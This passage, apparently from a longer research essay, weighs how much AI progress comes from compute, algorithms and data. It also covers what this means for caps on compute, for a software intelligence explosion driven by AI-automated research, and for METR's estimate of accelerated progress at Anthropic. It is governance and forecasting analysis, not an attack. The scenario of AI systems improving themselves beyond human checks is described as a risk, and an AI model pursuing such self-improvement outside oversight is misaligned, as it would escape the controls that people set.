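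The rate of progress also depends on the accuracy target. In Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halved every three weeks.

### Mixture-of-experts gains also grow

The twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume for mixture-of-experts layers may be too low for large budgets. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion weights to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The compute-equivalent gain rose as a power of the compute budget and was larger when a smaller share of the experts was active.

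From the smaller runs, they predicted a more than sevenfold gain in compute efficiency at $10^{22}$ operations for a model that activates 3.1 percent of its experts. To check this, they trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion weights, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion weights on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model had a slightly lower final loss with about one seventh of the compute.

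*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) also found that the gap widens with scale. Earlier work had predicted that dense models would overtake sparse ones at very large sizes, but it kept the number of training tokens fixed, which leaves very large models of both kinds undertrained and hurts the sparse ones more. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, interprets the newer results as a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$ operations, well above the estimate of Tian and colleagues for a budget a hundred times larger. The two groups agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution, deriving conditions under which extra experts mainly lower the scaling curve without making it steeper.

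If we replace the gain of 2 with 7 in the breakdown for 2023, the total rises to almost 12,000 and the LSTM-to-Transformer step's share falls from 72 to 63 percent. A larger share of the total would then depend on scale. But a gain of 7 probably gives 2023 too much credit, since the finely divided experts behind the larger gains became common later.

### Better data or better models?

None of these estimates isolates the effect of the training text's quality. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, cleaner data has the same effect as a model that learns more from the same data. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one collection of web text and left data out of their total because published estimates were too uncertain. They report that most older web collections are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the makers of one newer collection claim a tenfold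 gain.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains much of the progress that people credit to algorithms. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but does far better on tests. Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, close to what the tests contain. Millidge suggests measuring the effect by training an old and a new design on both old and new data with the same compute.

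An experiment published in September 2026 did almost exactly this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one public model recipe (an architecture with its optimiser and training settings) and one public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, made up of pages that a trained classifier picked as useful from a far larger web crawl. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ operations. A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

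At $10^{19}$ operations, newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7, so data accounts for about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. The two kinds of improvement seemed mostly independent, because adding together a separate effect for each explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But the combined gain was smaller than their product of 44. Going from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

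The experimenters warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory, which small runs don't need. Data selection, by contrast, may matter most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text. A large model can absorb more of it, and strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it many times. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes further and concludes that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

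The choice of tests probably favoured some collections too. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The experimenters suggest that little of this material helps with everyday multiple-choice questions. Programming tests might have ranked the collections differently.

Data has a smaller lead in a rough breakdown of one real case. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The post suggests that this 600-fold drop could be the product of a factor of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from more efficient code. These are guesses by someone who says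 they have no experience training language models, but they show how several modest gains can multiply into a large one.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree less than their totals suggest, because they measure different things over different periods.

| Estimate | Period | Compared with | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2014–2023 | Earlier models of all kinds | Loss, at whatever scale people used | 3.0 |
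| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | LSTM | Loss, extrapolated to $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations | 2.1 |
| The 2026 experiment on data and recipes | 2019–2025 | GPT-2 and its kind of data | Benchmarks, at $10^{19}$ operations | 1.57 |

The 2026 experiment starts from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it excludes the switch to the Transformer, the largest item in the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues. Their breakdown keeps the training text fixed and therefore excludes changes in data, which made the largest difference in the experiment. The Transformer can therefore account for most of the gain from architecture since 2012 while data accounts for most of the improvement at small scale since 2019.

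Data chosen for particular tasks also affects benchmark scores more than loss. One of Gundlach's co-authors, replying to Millidge's post, stressed that their figures concern loss and that they were not claiming to explain better capabilities.

Studies of capability at large scale tend to report much faster progress. In a 2026 newsletter, Ho guessed that all software improvements, including data and post-training, are worth about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach a given score on an index of benchmarks. This measure favors small models trained on a larger model's output, because it leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models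 from many benchmarks on one scale, also found a very wide range of rates. It had too few models at different scales to test whether the gains grow with compute.

Compute's share of the progress depends heavily on which rate of software improvement one accepts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the largest models grows about 5-fold a year, and cites a range of 2- to 6-fold for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 47 to 70 percent of the combined gain at those rates. Its share would be 41 percent if software contributed a 10-fold gain a year, and 28 percent if it contributed a 60-fold gain.

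The case for compute is stronger when progress is measured by loss. If compute budgets grew a millionfold and methods improved 3,360-fold, compute accounts for 63 percent of the progress, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers for 27 percent and everything else for 10 percent. With Whitfill's ninefold correction to Ho and colleagues' estimate, compute's share would be above 90 percent.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a more practical measure, the time people take to do consulting, data analysis and management tasks with the help of a language model. It attributes about 56 percent of the time saved through better models to compute. The other 44 percent comes from everything else, including people getting better at using the models.

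### When a gain needs both

If a new method works better with more compute, part of the improvement comes from the two together. Even with better data, researchers could not find a single correct way to divide that part into percentages like these.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example. Let $T$ be training compute, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $C$ the resulting capability:

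$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

Better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose $A$ and $T$ both rise from 1 to 10, raising capability from 1 to 100. The share of that gain credited to each depends on which rises first.

| Order | Factor from compute | Factor from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rises first | 10 | 10 |
| Algorithms improve first | 100 | 1 |

On a logarithmic scale, compute gets half the credit in the first order and all of it in the second. Both calculations are correct, and Shapley values average them to give compute 75 percent. This is a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't predict what would have happened if only one factor had changed.

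The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is a milder case. Suppose the gain from switching is a factor of about 6 at $10^{15}$ operations and 352 at $1.3\times10^{22}$, roughly as Gundlach and colleagues estimate. The new architecture then accounts for 8 percent of the total improvement if we switch before adding compute, and 26 percent if we add compute first.

Gains from compute can be hard to separate from gains from better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company whose chips do 60 percent of the work they could do in theory. When the company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure falls to 40 percent. Its engineers then write better software and bring it back to 60 percent. The company could call this a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms, while an outsider would see only more chips running at the same efficiency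 as before. Anyone who counts both the extra chips and the better software counts part of the gain twice.

### Gains outside pretraining

All the loss-based estimates concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out later training, such as instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They also leave out the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They barely reflect methods that make long texts practical to process, or that speed up computation on a chip without changing the number of operations.

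These omissions matter more for recent models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model. On three tests of science and mathematics, the improvement from early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. If compute doubles every six months, that is about twenty months of growth. But a reasoning model also writes far more tokens for every answer, so part of the gain requires extra compute each time the model runs. The estimate also covers only subjects where long reasoning helps a lot, and the gain would probably be smaller on a test of factual recall.

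Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on Epoch's capability index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which may have contributed to it, but compute and data also changed over the same period.

Reinforcement learning may depend on scale. Forethought points out that a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reward the solution, and that reinforcement learning levels off at much lower performance in small models than in larger ones trained for longer. If so, some of its gain should also be credited to the pretraining compute that made the model good enough to benefit from it. Nobody has published a curve showing how this gain changes with compute, though researchers have published one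 for the Transformer's gain.

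## What the answer means for forecasts and for limits on compute

If the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, part of what people measure as progress in methods is really growth in compute. Let $G(C,t)$ be the compute-equivalent gain, at a budget of $C$ operations, of the best methods known at time $t$ over some fixed older method. Its growth rate has two parts:

$$\frac{d\ln G}{dt} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \ln G}{\partial t}}_{\text{new methods}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \ln G}{\partial \ln C}\cdot\frac{d\ln C}{dt}}_{\text{known methods, more compute}}$$

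The second part is zero when compute stops growing. In the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew with compute as $C^{0.28}$. If compute budgets grow fivefold a year, this scaling alone raises the measured gain by 57 percent a year. If budgets stopped growing, the Transformer's lead would remain but stop widening. A forecast that applies the historical rate to a world with fixed compute therefore overestimates progress.

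Forethought estimates the difference with figures from an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In that version, better methods raised efficiency 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, doubling it about every 7 months. At a fixed $10^{18}$ operations, they raised it only 155-fold, doubling it about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, which accounts for a factor of perhaps 50 to 60 at that scale. That leaves a factor of about 3 for everything else, or one doubling every five to six years.

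These totals depend on the same tiny one-layer LSTMs as the later version. The September 2026 experiment on recipes and data is a more direct measurement because it held compute fixed. It showed a 15-fold gain over six years, or a doubling about every 18 months, not counting the switch to the Transformer.

### How long a cap would hold

Some proposals would limit the size of training runs. One, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, recommends a maximum of $10^{24}$ operations. If a dangerous capability takes $10^{27}$ operations with today's methods, developers who obey the cap would need a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency to reach that capability.

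| Assumed rate of progress | Efficiency doubles every | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Historical, with compute growing | 7 months | 6 years |
| Compute fixed at $10^{18}$ operations | 13 months | 11 years |
| Compute fixed at $10^{19}$ operations (2026 experiment) | 18 months | 15 years |

Nobody has measured the rate at a fixed $10^{24}$ operations, so the lower two rows only illustrate how much the assumption matters. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is close to the first row. Partly for this reason, it would also ban research on better algorithms, although it calls such a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea". Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a cap works better than its supporters thought and the case for the ban is weaker.

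A cap could still fail sooner than these rates suggest if it counts only a small model's own training and not that of the larger model it imitates. Anson Ho's 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of that model's training compute. Ho notes that imitation doesn't give the small model capabilities beyond the larger one's. It would therefore help capped developers catch up with existing models, but not overtake them.

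A large difference in compute may also produce only a small difference in performance. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns will let models with small budgets approach the best ones. With a scaling exponent of 0.093, for example, ten times the compute removes 19 percent of the reducible loss, which is a drop of 0.19 if the reducible loss is 1 but only about 0.04 if it is 0.2. If they are right, a cap on compute would hold back the best models less than the size of the cut suggests. But their model assumes that training means predicting text from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

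Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. If they don't, a cap can still slow the growth of capabilities, but it is hard to say where to set it.

### Letting compute grow while slowing research

Other proposals would do the reverse. Forethought cites *AI 2040*, which would let training runs grow from $10^{26}$ operations to $10^{32}$ in 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. If the best methods depend on scale, that progress would be harder to slow, because larger training budgets make a good method easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly miss it.

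More compute may also lead to methods that nobody can foresee yet. Forethought describes pools of ideas that each become useful only above a certain amount of compute. Past progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to future progress. Research at a fixed $10^{32}$ operations might find many methods that are worthless at $10^{27}$, so progress could be faster than the historical rate even if compute stopped growing.

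This argument is stronger against a late freeze than an early one. It is also speculative. Forethought supports it partly with an analogy to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do things no other primate brain can. No experiment has shown how many undiscovered methods a larger budget would make useful.

### Automated research on a fixed number of chips

Whether progress needs more compute is also central to the dispute over a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software, the improved software does better research, and progress accelerates without more chips.

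Economic models of this feedback loop depend on a number $r$, the returns to research. Doubling all the research effort ever spent multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. Suppose AI systems do all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research per month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the previous one. If $r$ is 1.5, every doubling takes 21 percent less time than the last. If $r$ is 0.75, it takes 26 percent more. If the first doubling took six months, the tenth would take about three weeks with the higher $r$ and four years with the lower.

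Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks such an explosion is quite possible and that a shortage of data wouldn't prevent it. But in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he grants that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve $r$, as in the example above, and he writes that it "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

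Published estimates of $r$ lie on both sides of 1, and Ho finds errors in both directions. The estimates assume that software becomes about three times as efficient each year, and Ho's own guess of tenfold would raise them. But they also attribute to research gains that came from larger training runs, which makes them too high. He concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think, though still possible. Automated researchers might find methods that work unusually well at a fixed budget, or make rapid progress by building better training data and practice problems. Most of the gain in the 2026 experiment came from better data, which gives the second route some support.

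In a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) sorted past advances by whether they help at small scale. He calls layer normalisation, a newer position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) compute-independent, because together they gave a gain of about 3.5 in a model with 165 million weights. He classes the Transformer as compute-dependent, and earlier work put its gain at 10 to 50 at large scale. He estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain so far, and infers that fixed compute would slow automated research.

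The evidence for this division is limited, because Josephson's team ran its experiments at one model size and relied on the literature for the rest. Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few developers could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

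The Transformer's history supports Davidson's view. By the figures Forethought quotes, it was already six times as efficient as the LSTM at $10^{15}$ operations, so nobody needed a huge budget to discover it. But small experiments can also mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

### Twice the speed at Anthropic

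In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

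METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The estimate shows that progress can speed up while training compute grows at its usual pace, but it doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be helping researchers. If compute and better methods used to contribute equally to progress, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Research also needs compute for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes about nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates that researchers now get about ten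 times as much done.

Anthropic may also have expanded its experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Tripling progress takes 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays fixed, but only three times if research compute triples too. Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, and that limits on research compute would be more useful than people assume.

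A limit on the largest training run still lets developers run as many smaller experiments as they like to look for better methods. If AI tripled the rate at which they found those methods, the 11 years in the table would shrink to less than four.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the doubling strong evidence against the view that a shortage of compute would stop faster research almost immediately. He still thinks a shortage could matter later, and says the estimate doesn't settle how much progress depends on larger training runs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but that forecast concerns a company whose compute is growing.

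The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's may have done the same a year later. If so, the doubling is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research.

### Is scale losing its lead?

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, but the supply of training text is finite. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything and expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

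Events in 2026 support part of this. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so better methods probably mattered more than before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also reports rapid gains in public models. But Sutskever's doubt about a hundredfold increase in compute remains untested, and such an increase takes almost three years at fivefold growth a year.

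Sutskever also said that models generalise far worse than people, and do better on tests than in real work. METR's estimate can't be used to check this, because it covers well-specified tasks. Epoch AI looked for the earlier acceleration around 2024 and found it in three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, which fits Sutskever's complaint.

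Sara Hooker argues more broadly in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights beats Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

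These comparisons are good evidence that size alone is a poor guide to capability, but training compute also depends on the amount of data. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 had 22 times fewer weights than Falcon but, by the usual rule of thumb, used only about five times less training compute. Llama 3 also had better data and methods, so its better performance doesn't show that more compute has stopped helping. To show that, researchers would have to train models using the same current methods with increasing amounts of compute and find that the gains disappear. Developers still seem to expect gains from size. Moonshot, for example, went from Kimi Linear to the far larger K3.
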